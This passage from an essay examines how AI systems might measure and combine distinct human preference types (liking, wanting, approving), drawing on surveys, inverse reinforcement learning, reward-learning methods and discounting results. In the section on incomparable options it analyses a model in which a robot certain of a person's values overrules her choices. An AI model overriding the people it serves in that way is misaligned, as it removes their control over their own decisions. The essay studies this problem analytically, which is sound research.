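Frankfurt's account also raises a problem for anyone who would let approval settle every conflict. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Frankfurt later asked about higher-order attitudes a question similar to the one he had asked about desires. A woman whose parents taught her that rest is laziness may disapprove of taking a day off and wish that she didn't. Her disapproval is then in much the same position as the addict's craving, in that it moves her and she would rather it did not. A system that measured only whether she approved of resting would miss this. (Asking whether she approves of her disapproval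 would help, though she could have doubts about that answer too.)

### How often the types disagree in ordinary choices

Addicts and brain-damaged rats are extreme cases, and they don't show how often the types conflict when someone is choosing a job. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) had about 2,700 people imagine such choices. They were patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and Cornell students. In one scenario, the first job paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and the second paid $140,000 but allowed only six. For each scenario, most people said which option they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier (or, in some versions, more satisfied with life).

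The answers matched 83 percent of the time. When they didn't, the mismatches were often lopsided. Among students who expected one of the two jobs to make them happier, 23 percent expected to be happier in the job with more sleep but would choose the better-paid one, and only 1 percent did the reverse. If the mismatches had come only from careless answers, the two figures should have been closer. In every scenario where one option offered more money, people chose that option more often than they expected it to make them happier.

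The size of the decision mattered too. Only 5 percent of students gave conflicting answers about whether to take an apple or an orange, but 38 percent did about whether to follow a passion or pursue a more practical career. Nearly all of that 38 percent would choose the practical career but expected to be happier following their passion. Both figures exclude students who expected no difference in happiness.

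These rates depend on the options the researchers offered. Benjamin and colleagues gave some people the same career choice at three different salaries. About 12 percent gave conflicting answers at any one salary, but 22 percent did so for at least one of the three. Someone whose answers agree on one job offer might give conflicting answers on another, so the 83 percent is not a fixed rate at which choice and happiness agree.

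Some respondents also said which option they would *want themselves* to choose, which is close to saying which one they approve of. In 28 percent of cases, this differed from the option they said they would choose. The representative sample, which had the fewest conflicts between choice and happiness, was not asked this question. Among the patients and students who were, choice and happiness conflicted in 11 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the wording. People therefore seem to depart from what they approve of at least as often as from what they expect to make them happy.

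Most of the students did not regard the conflicts between choice and happiness as errors. When Benjamin and colleagues asked them about any such conflicts in their answers, only 7 percent said they had made a mistake, and 23 percent thought they would regret them. Many explained that they were weighing their own happiness against their family's, or short-lived happiness against a long-term career.

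The survey still doesn't fully measure Nandi's three types. Expected happiness is a forecast of liking, which may be wrong. A choice on paper also leaves out most of what makes wanting distinctive, because the respondent has no cake in front of her. I expect that, at least for food, the types conflict more often in real choices than in a questionnaire, but the survey can't show whether that's true.

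The same group later studied a decision with real consequences. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014) compared how 561 medical students ranked hospital residencies with how they expected each one to affect their well-being. The trade-offs in the students' choices were closer to those implied by their expected life satisfaction than by how happy they expected to feel. This suggests that considered judgements played a large part in the choice, as you might expect when people have months to decide.

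### Other lists, and when to add a type

Economists and psychologists divided preferences differently before Nandi. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a decision, from experienced utility, how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is. Experienced utility is close to liking. Decision utility differs from wanting because it reflects whichever considerations determined the choice. A dieter who craves cake but refuses it wants it a great deal, but gives it little weight in his decision.

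Kahneman and colleagues also divide experienced utility by time. Instant utility is what a person reports during an experience, and remembered utility is what they report afterwards. People make systematic errors in remembering, which can lead them to prefer a clearly worse option. For example, a patient might remember a painful treatment as milder because it ended gently, and choose it over a shorter one with less total pain. Nandi considered adding remembered preferences as a further type, along with disgust and others, but the final list includes liking as a single type.

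Sotala, by contrast, concentrates on liking. He tentatively conjectures that things people want but don't like are closer to unwelcome compulsions than to values. This fits the cocaine users well, but it fits the students who would choose the practical career less well, since most of them presumably wouldn't describe their career plans as a compulsion.

A much longer list would sort preferences by subject, such as food, sex, religion, politics, art and work. A learner can infer a lot from the subject. Someone might give up a window seat for £10 but refuse to break a religious rule about food at any price, and people are more likely to misreport their politics than their taste in seats. But a subject is not an attitude, and neither were the looks or wealth of May's marriage partners, so sorting by subject supplements sorting by attitude rather than replacing it.

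One reader of Nandi's post suggested adding "deserving". People who suffered emotional abuse as children may want to be happy but believe that they don't deserve it. Recording this belief as disapproval might lead a machine to treat it as a considered judgement and withhold its help. Two people may turn down a holiday and say that they shouldn't go, one because she has work to finish and the other because she thinks she is worthless, and a good friend would respond to them differently.

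One reason to add a type, then, is that it changes what the system ought to do, even when the existing types are all the same. Another is that it improves predictions. Benjamin and colleagues tested for such an improvement, although they added considerations such as family happiness and social status rather than attitudes. The students' expected happiness accounted for 38 percent of the variation in their choices. Adding eleven other considerations raised this only to 41 percent overall, but for the choice between passion and a practical career it rose from 24 to 37 percent. An addition that barely improves predictions for most decisions may therefore improve them a good deal for the important ones.

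In the third kind of evidence, researchers change one attitude and the other stays the same. This kind of evidence separated liking from wanting, but it doesn't yet exist for approval or deserving. I think approval belongs on the list anyway, because the unwilling addict and the willing one should get different treatment. The case for deserving so far rests on examples, which are also all that Nandi offered for the independence of the original three. Every addition has a drawback, since it doubles the number of possible combinations and gives the system another quantity that it might measure badly.

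## How can each type of preference be measured?

Nandi proposes a different method for measuring each type. For liking, a camera records people's faces in daily life, and software turns their expressions into numbers. For wanting, a system applies inverse reinforcement learning to people's behavior. For approving, people assign a number to each state on a list they are given.

All three instruments have to cover the same states so that their results can be combined. One of Nandi's examples is taxi drivers, whose states might include waiting at the airport with an empty cab. A driver might look bored there, go back every morning, and rate their approval of it 6 out of 10. The system would then have three numbers for the same state, but they are useful only if each measures the right attitude.

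### Faces and liking

A face can reveal liking only if people usually show pleasure when they feel it (reliability) and seldom show it when they don't (specificity). Nandi supports using faces by citing a 1994 study of labour pain and a 2012 study of household robots that recognise expressions. But labour pain is much stronger than the pleasure of a tidy living room, so it is probably easier to see on a face.

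Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence on expressions of six emotions, including happiness, anger and fear. The best estimate of reliability comes from a pooled analysis of 76 studies and 4,487 people, in which people made the expected expression in 22 percent of emotional episodes on average. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measured emotion was 0.31, so one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

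There is no similar estimate of specificity, because most studies don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion. Barrett and colleagues' examples are not encouraging. Many people think that a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, signals genuine happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the winners' own reports of happiness did.

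In an invented example, the household robot watches the dieter eat. He enjoys half of his meals, and smiles during 22 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. If he smiles, the chance that he is enjoying his meal is 0.22/(0.22 + 0.10), or about 69 percent. If he doesn't, it is 0.78/(0.78 + 0.90), or about 46 percent, so the robot has learned almost nothing. Watching more meals would help if the misleading smiles were random. But if he mostly smiles at his guests, the robot will conclude that he enjoys whatever he serves at parties, no matter how many meals it watches.

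The choice of training data can make this worse. People's faces match the expected expression for an emotion much better when they are asked to pose it than when they feel it. A system trained on posed faces would therefore learn what people think happiness looks like.

Later studies give mixed evidence on how well faces reveal emotions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that they portrayed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with moderate reliability and specificity. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal emotion perception in a Tanzanian community, which suggests that the culture of the people who label the training images matters too. However, *How emotion is experienced and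 expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Faces may therefore carry more information than a short list of standard expressions can capture, but a real pattern across thousands of videos can still be a poor guide to whether a particular man is enjoying a slice of cake.

Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) argue in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* that people also express emotion with the rest of their bodies, which supports Nandi's suggestion to record body language too.

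Liking should be easier to detect than most emotions, because the robot only has to tell pleasant from unpleasant. In 1983, researchers gave babies a cookie, took it away, and interpreted their scowls as anger. According to Barrett and colleagues, members of the same team later concluded that such movements are signs of unpleasantness or distress more generally. A scowl may therefore not show anger in particular, but it gives roughly the information a measure of liking needs.

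The alternative is to ask people how much they are enjoying something. This was enough to show that apathetic Parkinson's patients still liked the taste of milkshakes. But Nandi also measures approval by asking, so the same bias can affect both measurements. A dieter who is ashamed of enjoying cake may understate both how much he likes it and how much he approves of it, which would make the two types look more alike than they are.

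### Behaviour and wanting

Inverse reinforcement learning does not isolate wanting, because behaviour depends on everything that went into a decision. The taxi driver may go back to the airport because his rent is due. A system that records this as wanting has misclassified some of his approval, or at least his plans.

Inverse reinforcement learning also needs assumptions that a learner cannot get from behaviour. Adding arbitrary scores to states can leave the best course of action unchanged, but a learner can resolve that ambiguity by watching people in enough different settings. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes another ambiguity that remains however many settings the learner observes.

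They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what he values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all his biases. The learner sees only the behaviour, π = *p*(*R*), and has to work out both parts. Suppose the dieter eats cake whenever it is in front of him. Three accounts fit perfectly:

| Account | Value of eating the cake | Value of leaving it | How he chooses |
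|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward *R* | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest value |
| Anti-rational, with reward −*R* | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest value |
| Reflex, with no reward | 0 | 0 | Eats cake whatever it is worth |

The same construction works for any behaviour. One account assigns a value of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, which makes him perfectly rational. A second reverses the sign of every value and has him seek the lowest, which produces the same behaviour. A third writes his behaviour directly into the planner, so the reward makes no difference. All three accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, including those that nobody has observed yet.

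This wouldn't matter much if prediction were the only aim. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the same result, compares it with two physical theories that make identical predictions, either of which scientists could use. But the robot can't treat the accounts of the dieter as interchangeable, because it should serve cake if he values it and hide it if he is anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall on some reward function consistent with everything it has seen.

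When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that contains the simplest account of the dieter can run that account's planner on its reward to get his behaviour. A few more lines turn that behaviour into any of the accounts in the table, so each of these is at most a few lines longer than the simplest account. Simplicity doesn't distinguish a sensible account from its opposite either, since turning (*p*, *R*) into (−*p*, −*R*) takes only two minus signs.

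A sensible account is probably longer than the ones in the table, because it has to include the size of each of the person's biases in each situation. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A learner that favored short programs would therefore tend to reject the account we consider correct. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer, but they don't prove it. Their proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible account was a single character.

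Inverse reinforcement learning can still be useful. Boltzmann rationality excludes the anti-rational dieter by assuming that people are more likely to choose what is better for them. This assumption is safe enough for a map app, since drivers do want to reach their destinations. It is less safe for the dieter, because the model treats errors as random. If he gives in to cake every evening, the model will interpret his weakness as a strong preference for it.

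Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they are partly about what counts as acting reasonably. People must share many of them, since we often agree about when someone is being irrational. But we sometimes disagree, and in one experiment some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

Examining how a person reasons may help identify their preferences when their behavior is ambiguous. In a poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have inferred from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites, but her reasoning would show which one she has. Neuroscientists similarly separated wanting from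 liking by intervening in the brain rather than relying on choices. Both approaches still require an assumption about what the parts of the person's reasoning or brain represent.

Nandi's other instruments might also help rule out the anti-rational dieter, who would be unlikely to smile at the cake and say that he loved it. But smiling and speaking are behaviour too, so an anti-rational account could also explain them, and the robot has to assume that smiles and statements usually mean what they seem to mean. That assumption is reasonable, and combining several instruments makes better use of it than relying on choices alone.

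### Ratings and approving

Asking about approval seems more direct, because approval is a judgement that people can report. But a numerical rating relies on the person having an opinion about each state, using the numbers consistently, and being honest.

People use scales in very different ways. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for being factual and 86.8 for being well written. Thirty-three people gave all seven qualities the same rating. Such ratings are weak evidence of what someone would give up to get more of one quality, which a reward function has to represent.

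Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make us look good. The dieter may disapprove of cake more strongly when his doctor is asking. This complicates Nandi's definition of approval, which includes whether something fits a person's self-image, and so includes a wish to be the sort of person who refuses cake. The error is only the disapproval that he expresses for the doctor's benefit and would drop if he were alone.

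People also have limited knowledge of what influences them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people judge four products after reading a description, then either customer reviews or an AI summary of reviews, and then the other. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes changed their judgements more. They may not have noticed the summaries' influence, but someone can also reasonably think that the less helpful source swayed her.

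In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked about influence more directly. Fifty people who regularly handled email at work read pairs of imaginary emails and chose which one they would rather have AI help with. The 16 emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. After making 15 choices each (750 in total), the participants ranked the four factors by importance.

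Participants ranked urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06, and effort a close second at 2.18. But in their choices, effort correlated most with how strongly they preferred help, at about 0.6, while the correlation for urgency was about zero. Weights based on the participants' rankings predicted 57.7 percent of choices, compared with 58.9 percent for equal weights and 61.3 percent for weights based on behaviour.

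Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion of people's preferences, because the participants ranked effort almost as high as urgency. The behavioural weights were also tested on the same 750 choices they came from, which probably makes them look more accurate than they are. An average effect of zero for urgency may hide opposite effects for different kinds of email. People wanted help more with urgent routine emails than with urgent unfamiliar ones, although this interaction was not statistically significant.

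Still, the participants seem to have exaggerated the role of urgency. They mentioned it in 20 percent of the reasons they gave when choosing, but in 66 percent of their later reflections. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that a deadline sounds more professional than a wish to avoid hard work.

People can know whether they approve of something without knowing why they chose it. For example, an office worker can be wrong about what makes her ask for help but right that she approves of getting it. These experiments are therefore a good reason to distrust people's explanations of their choices, but a weaker reason to distrust their approval ratings.

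### What people say matters and what they reward

PRISM participants also used the AI systems they had been asked about. They began each conversation with a prompt that went to up to four models, and scored each answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues used 29,347 of these answers, from 21 models, to test whether people who said a quality mattered more to them also gave it more weight when scoring answers.

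At first, participants' stated priorities didn't seem to predict their ratings. The researchers measured each quality by a feature of the text. For being factual, for example, they counted numerals and capitalised words per 100 words. When a participant's stated priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher, the weight of the matching feature was only 0.09 rating points higher, which is indistinguishable from zero.

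But participants did not see answers with more numerals and names as more factual. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. With this measure, the extra weight rose to 0.93 points. It averaged −0.06 when they deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality, so participants were not just favoring models that were good at everything. Averaging over many people may explain part of the improvement, and the new measure describes a model's reputation rather than the particular answer. Even so, much of the apparent conflict between what people said and what they rewarded came from a bad measure of what they meant.

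The survey also didn't ask participants about answer length, although longer answers got higher ratings, by 5.6 points for each standard deviation of length. Participants who requested shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. Participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how much weight they gave length, so a system should ask about length directly to learn how long its answers should be.

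Even accurate answers may not help much with prediction. A model that ignored individual differences correctly ordered 65.8 percent of pairs of answers. The best personal information the researchers tried improved this by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model improved it by 1.11. People did have stable differences in taste, but a median of six conversations each was too few to estimate them well.

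### Telling an AI or showing it

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared statements and choices as ways of conveying preferences to an AI. The 267 American participants chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them, and then made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers gave one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's earlier choices and another copy the written instructions, and had both predict the new choices. The AI's choices could determine the participants' bonuses.

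| Information given to the AI | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the participant's earlier choices | 73% |
| The participant's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Two earlier choices could be enough to match the written instructions, provided they did not come from the easiest questions. Although earlier choices generally had the advantage, the instructions worked better for 28 percent of participants. Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. When one method was better, only 56 percent picked it, which is not significantly better than chance.

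Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. The AI-written instructions support this by showing that words can convey nearly all the useful information in the choices. But the AI worked from the record of choices, so its instructions don't show that the participants knew their preferences and merely expressed them badly. Some participants may have had no clear idea of their own attitude to risk.

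Some preferences are also harder to describe. Someone may prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 percent chance of a bigger one, but prefer a 20 percent chance of the bigger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller one. The second choice only divides both probabilities by four, so someone who maximises expected utility would not switch. Ellis and Huang tested for four such patterns. Each additional pattern a participant showed was associated with a drop of 4.1 percentage points in the accuracy of predictions from instructions, but only 2.6 points for predictions from choices.

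This experiment favors choices because the test was to predict more choices. If a participant made the same mistake in both rounds, an AI that copied it would get credit. The experiment therefore shows that choices are a slightly better guide to future choices, at least for lotteries. To find out which method better conveys what people approve of, researchers would need another standard, such as how satisfied people are in hindsight.

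The two sources led to different predictions in about a quarter of cases. Which source an AI follows when they conflict also depends on the model. When given both, Claude followed the written instructions in 67 percent of its conflicting cases, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49 percent of its own.

### Conflicting preferences or bad measurements?

Nandi suggests that when an AI's measures disagree, it can take this as a sign that one may be wrong and ask the person. This is sensible, but the dieter's measures should disagree even if they are all perfect. If the AI treats every disagreement as an error, it will try to correct the conflicts that Nandi wanted it to recognise.

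One way to tell the two apart is to improve the measurement and see whether the disagreement shrinks. In PRISM it shrank when the researchers measured qualities as people perceived them, and in the lottery experiment it nearly disappeared when an AI wrote the instructions. Both disagreements therefore seem to be mostly problems of measurement or communication. The email study is harder to classify. The participants most likely misjudged what drove their choices, but some may have ranked urgency first because they thought it *should* decide when they get help. Their ranking would then be a form of approval, which their choices would not contradict.

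Better measurement probably won't remove disagreements between types of preference, and people will probably often endorse both sides of them. Few of the students who would choose a job that they expected to make them less happy called that choice a mistake. The Parkinson's patients who took more medication than their doctors prescribed wanted it more without liking it more, and a better questionnaire would not remove that difference. Measurement error and real disagreement can also occur together. The cocaine users who pressed one button more often while insisting that they had pressed both equally were wrong about their behaviour, but their wanting also conflicted with what they thought the drug was worth, and correcting their count of the presses would not resolve that conflict.

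## How can several preference types be represented in a learning system?

Suppose the dieter can have cake, fruit or a biscuit for dessert, and that the instruments work well enough to score each attitude from 0 to 10:

| Dessert | Liking | Wanting | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Fruit | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Biscuit | 3 | 2 | 4 |

He likes and wants cake more than fruit but approves of fruit more, and he likes, wants and approves of fruit more than the biscuit. Most current systems would store one number per dessert. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), modelling preferences "at best" compresses a reward with many dimensions into a single one. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that newer variants of the method still aim to do this.

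### One hidden reward

One way to use several kinds of evidence is to assume that the dieter has a single reward function, and that his choices, ratings and remarks are all imperfect signs of it. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, do this with four kinds of feedback: demonstrations of a task, comparisons between two attempts, ratings, and stops, in which a supervisor interrupts a machine that is doing badly. They combine them with Bayes' rule:

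P(R | feedback) ∝ P(R) × P(demonstrations | R) × P(comparisons | R) × P(ratings | R) × P(stops | R).

Each factor after P(R) is the probability of that feedback if R were the true reward. The cut-off points in the model for ratings can be unevenly spaced, so a 4 need not be twice as good as a 2. In the model for stops, a stop becomes more likely as the machine's mistakes add up. Nobody has to set the relative weight of ratings and stops by hand.

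Multiplying the factors is valid only if the signals are independent once the reward is known. This assumption is reasonable for two measures of the same attitude, but not for the dieter's choices and his approval. Suppose he picks cake over fruit on nine evenings out of ten, and says nine times out of ten that he approves more of fruit. If the learner treats all 20 observations as equally noisy signs of one reward, ten favour cake and ten favour fruit, so its best estimate is that he is indifferent. With 200 observations in the same proportions, it would reach the same wrong estimate with more confidence.

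Baur and colleagues also allow the learner to estimate how noisy each signal is. It could then treat the dieter's choices as informative and his statements as coin tosses, which makes the 20 answers about 40 times more likely than indifference does. Treating his statements as informative and his choices as coin tosses works equally well. Either way, the learner discards one of his attitudes. (A probability distribution over conflicting rewards still assumes that only one of them is right, and a model with several types of user still gives each user one reward.)

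In six simulated tasks, learning a single reward from all four kinds of feedback together scored between 93.5 and 100, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly what a system achieves when trained on the true reward. Learning a separate reward from each kind and averaging them scored only 54.9 and 47.3 on two small grid tasks, where the joint method scored 100 and 95.3. The grid tasks needed one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. A simulated moon landing needed 32 demonstrations and 256 each of comparisons, ratings and stops. Part of the benefit came from having more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues held the total fixed, a single informative kind often beat a mixture of all four on the grids, though mixtures still did at least as well on the harder tasks.

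They also corrupted the signals one at a time. On two of the grids, the system kept at least 90 percent of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were unreliable, but only 38 to 50 percent when the demonstrations were. This is good evidence that the method can cope with noise, but it doesn't show how the method handles conflicting attitudes, because a program generated all the feedback from one true reward. The method would suit a robot that has to combine the dieter's smiles and questionnaire answers into one estimate of liking.

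### One reward function per type

Nandi proposes keeping three reward functions, which record cake as (8, 9, 2) and fruit as (4, 3, 7). This preserves the conflict and the strength of each attitude, but it needs the most data because every state requires three measurements. Ranking cake and fruit also requires a rule for combining the three functions.

If a person has several utilities, a learner that models only one will misclassify some of her trade-offs as errors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models someone who chooses between two options by weighing her utilities, with weights that vary slightly from one decision to the next.

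We can apply this to the dieter by leaving out wanting and assuming that a point of liking is comparable to a point of approval. If liking has weight *w* and approval has weight 1 − *w*, cake's score exceeds fruit's by 4*w* − 5(1 − *w*). On Monday *w* is 0.6, so he chooses cake, which scores 0.4 higher. On Tuesday *w* is 0.5, so he chooses fruit, which scores 0.5 higher. The learner would mistake one of these choices for an error. But fruit scores higher than the biscuit at every weight, so he always chooses fruit over the biscuit.

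In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the apparent noise is proportional to the difference between the two leads. Cake leads fruit by 4 points on liking and −5 on approval, a difference of 9. Fruit leads the biscuit by 1 and 3, a difference of 2. The noise is therefore 4.5 times as large for cake and fruit as for fruit and the biscuit. The standard model of noisy choice uses the same noise for every pair. Choices that are unusually changeable for some pairs could be a clue that a person is trading one attitude off against another, but a change of setting can also make choices vary, as it did for the adviser who taught in a different building each day.

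### A ranking with gaps

A more cautious system could record only the comparisons on which all three types agree. It would rank fruit above the biscuit and leave cake unranked against both. This is a partial ordering, which is transitive but not complete. As with the careers in law and philosophy, leaving two options unranked doesn't mean they are equally good.

A partial ordering needs less precise data than three reward functions because only the order within each type matters. However, it ignores how much the types disagree. If he approved of cake at 6.9 instead of 2, cake would still be unranked against fruit, even though he likes and wants cake far more and approves of it only slightly less.

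People could also report the gaps directly if researchers let them answer "I can't compare these". Benavoli and colleagues complain that the data used to align AI systems are generally collected without this option. The gaps would be hard to infer from choices alone, as *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues.

Leaving out the answer "incomparable" can change what a robot does. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a robot can act, do nothing or let the person decide. If it is certain what she values and thinks she makes mistakes, it never lets her decide. Forcing a rational person to choose between options she can't compare makes her look as if she makes mistakes, so the robot may overrule her because of the question's format. If she can say that the options are incomparable, this problem disappears, and letting her decide is never a dominated option. But a robot that is certain of a person's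 values would still overrule her if she does make mistakes. The dieter presumably makes some, so his robot needs to be uncertain about what he values as well as able to leave some options unranked.

### Armstrong's partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who showed with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't identify a person's preferences, proposed looking for them in the person's own mental models. Someone deciding whether to walk or run home thinks about a few things, such as how tired she is and whether a friend is waiting. She ignores the GDP of Sweden and the position of the Voyager 2 space probe. *Partial preferences and models* calls the things she considers foreground variables and everything else background variables. A partial preference says that one setting of the foreground is better than another, as long as the background stays within its usual range. (If Voyager 2 were about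 to land on her head, it would affect her decision to run.)

The dieter might have the partial preferences "cake tastes better than fruit" and "fruit is better for me than cake", each with a weight for its strength. Armstrong would find them by asking about brief imagined situations. If the dieter replies with a long chain of reasoning, *simple and composite partial preferences* treats the answer as several partial preferences joined together. With this format, nobody has to decide in advance that there are three types. However, it would record a craving only if the craving appeared in one of the dieter's mental models, so it could miss some of his wanting.

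Two settings of the foreground can't express "the more people smile, the better the world is", because it ranks a series of worlds. *toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* therefore used a preorder, which can rank any number of worlds and leave others unranked. It gives worlds ranked in a circle the same utility, so it would treat May's 17 students as indifferent between the three marriage partners. Armstrong later marked both definitions as obsolete.

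The aim is to turn all the partial preferences into one utility function. Armstrong first tried adding them up, but *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* explains why this fails. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, A to C, B to D and B to E, each with a weight of 1. If the winner of each comparison gains half a point and the loser loses half a point, A and B both end up with 1 point, even though the person prefers A to B, because B appears in more comparisons. If B also beat another option, F, it would score higher than A.

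Armstrong's replacement chooses utilities to minimise the squared differences between the gap separating two options and the weight of the preference between them, counting errors on heavier preferences more. In the example, this gives A 2/3, B 0, C −2/3, and D and E −1 each. The gap between A and C is 4/3, a compromise between the direct comparison, which implies 1, and the comparisons of A with B and B with C, which together imply 2.

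Suppose the dieter's preference for the taste of cake has a weight of 4 and his preference for the healthiness of fruit has a weight of 5. The best value for cake's lead over fruit is then

(4 × 4 − 5 × 5) / (4 + 5) = −1,

so fruit wins by 1. Meta-preferences can change this by raising or lowering the weights. If he wants to feel less guilty about food, and that wish has a weight of 2 and lowers the health preference from 5 to 3, the lead becomes (16 − 9)/7 = 1, and cake wins. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the full procedure as sorting the preferences by level and combining them from the top down, so that the highest meta-preferences affect how the system handles everything below them.

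Armstrong's *synthesising divergent preferences* argues for keeping a losing preference in a very weak form rather than deleting it, partly because most AI catastrophes involve utility functions that are too simple. But the final utility function doesn't show which preferences produced it. Fruit's lead of 1 could come from the dieter's conflict or from a single mild preference for fruit, so a system that needs to recognise the conflict also has to keep the original list of preferences.

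The method can produce strange values when two groups of options are never compared. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies it to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot thinks it is bad for an egg to move along the belt, but has no preference between eggs on the belt and eggs elsewhere. The method gives both groups the same average utility, so some positions on the belt get a positive value for no good reason. The robot also has a meta-preference that only preferences about the bins should matter, which happens to remove the problem.

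A reader of the post on preorders pointed out that someone could have preferences among good worlds and among terrible ones without having compared the two groups. The method would then treat the average good world and the average terrible world as equally good. The obvious remedy is to ask the person to compare the groups, but someone first has to notice that the comparison is missing.

Armstrong invented the robot's preferences because he couldn't find a real learning system transparent enough to use. The example therefore shows how the calculation works, but not whether anyone could collect such preferences from people. It also leaves open how the robot should treat a purple cube. Armstrong later worked on related questions, including how an AI's goals should change as its model of the world changes, which he discusses in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*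 (2022).

### When the types discount the future differently

Suppose the dieter will be offered cake at a party on Friday. Eating it would give him 10 units of liking that day, and refusing it would give him 6 units of approval on Saturday. Each day of waiting multiplies the value of liking by 0.5 and the value of approval by 0.9, and a unit of liking counts as much as a unit of approval. When the party is *d* days away, eating the cake is worth 10 × 0.5^d and refusing it is worth 6 × 0.9^(d+1).

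| Day | Days until the party | Eating the cake | Refusing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 2 | 2.50 | 4.37 |
| Thursday | 1 | 5.00 | 4.86 |
| Friday | 0 | 10.00 | 5.40 |

On Wednesday he plans to refuse the cake, and on Friday he eats it, although he has learned nothing new. This couldn't happen if both types had the same discount factor γ. The ratio of the two values would be 10γ^d / (6γ^(d+1)) = 10/(6γ), which doesn't depend on *d*, so he would prefer the same option on both days. A learner with one reward and one discount factor, such as Baur and colleagues', would have to treat either the plan or the choice as a mistake.

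On all three days, eating the cake is better for liking and refusing it is better for approval. A partial ordering therefore never ranks the two options, which is the only reason it doesn't reverse.

Nandi anticipated the problem, suggesting that people may prioritize liking in the short term and approval in the longer term. In that case, according to the post, the separate reward functions can't be combined into one unless the state includes time. For the dieter, that means the time since he made the plan. If the robot's state on Friday records that two days have passed, the robot can keep using Wednesday's values of 2.50 and 4.37 and help him refuse the cake.

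Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proved more generally that no method of combining types can meet all the following conditions if the types may have different discount factors. Each type, and the combination, must follow the usual rules of expected utility and stick to its plans. The combination must be indifferent between two plans whenever every type is. Every type must have some influence, and the method must work for any set of preferences.

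The main step of the proof uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. The future value of type *i* counts for *w*ᵢγᵢ when each type uses its own discount factor, and for *w*ᵢγ when the combination uses a single discount factor γ. These two amounts must be equal for each type, so all the discount factors must be the same.

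Pitis illustrates the result with someone who can work or play each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Always working is worth 3, playing once and then always working is worth 3.2, and playing twice first is worth 3.18, so the best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow, by the same calculation, the best plan is to play for one more day, so the person never starts work and ends up always playing, which is worth only 1.

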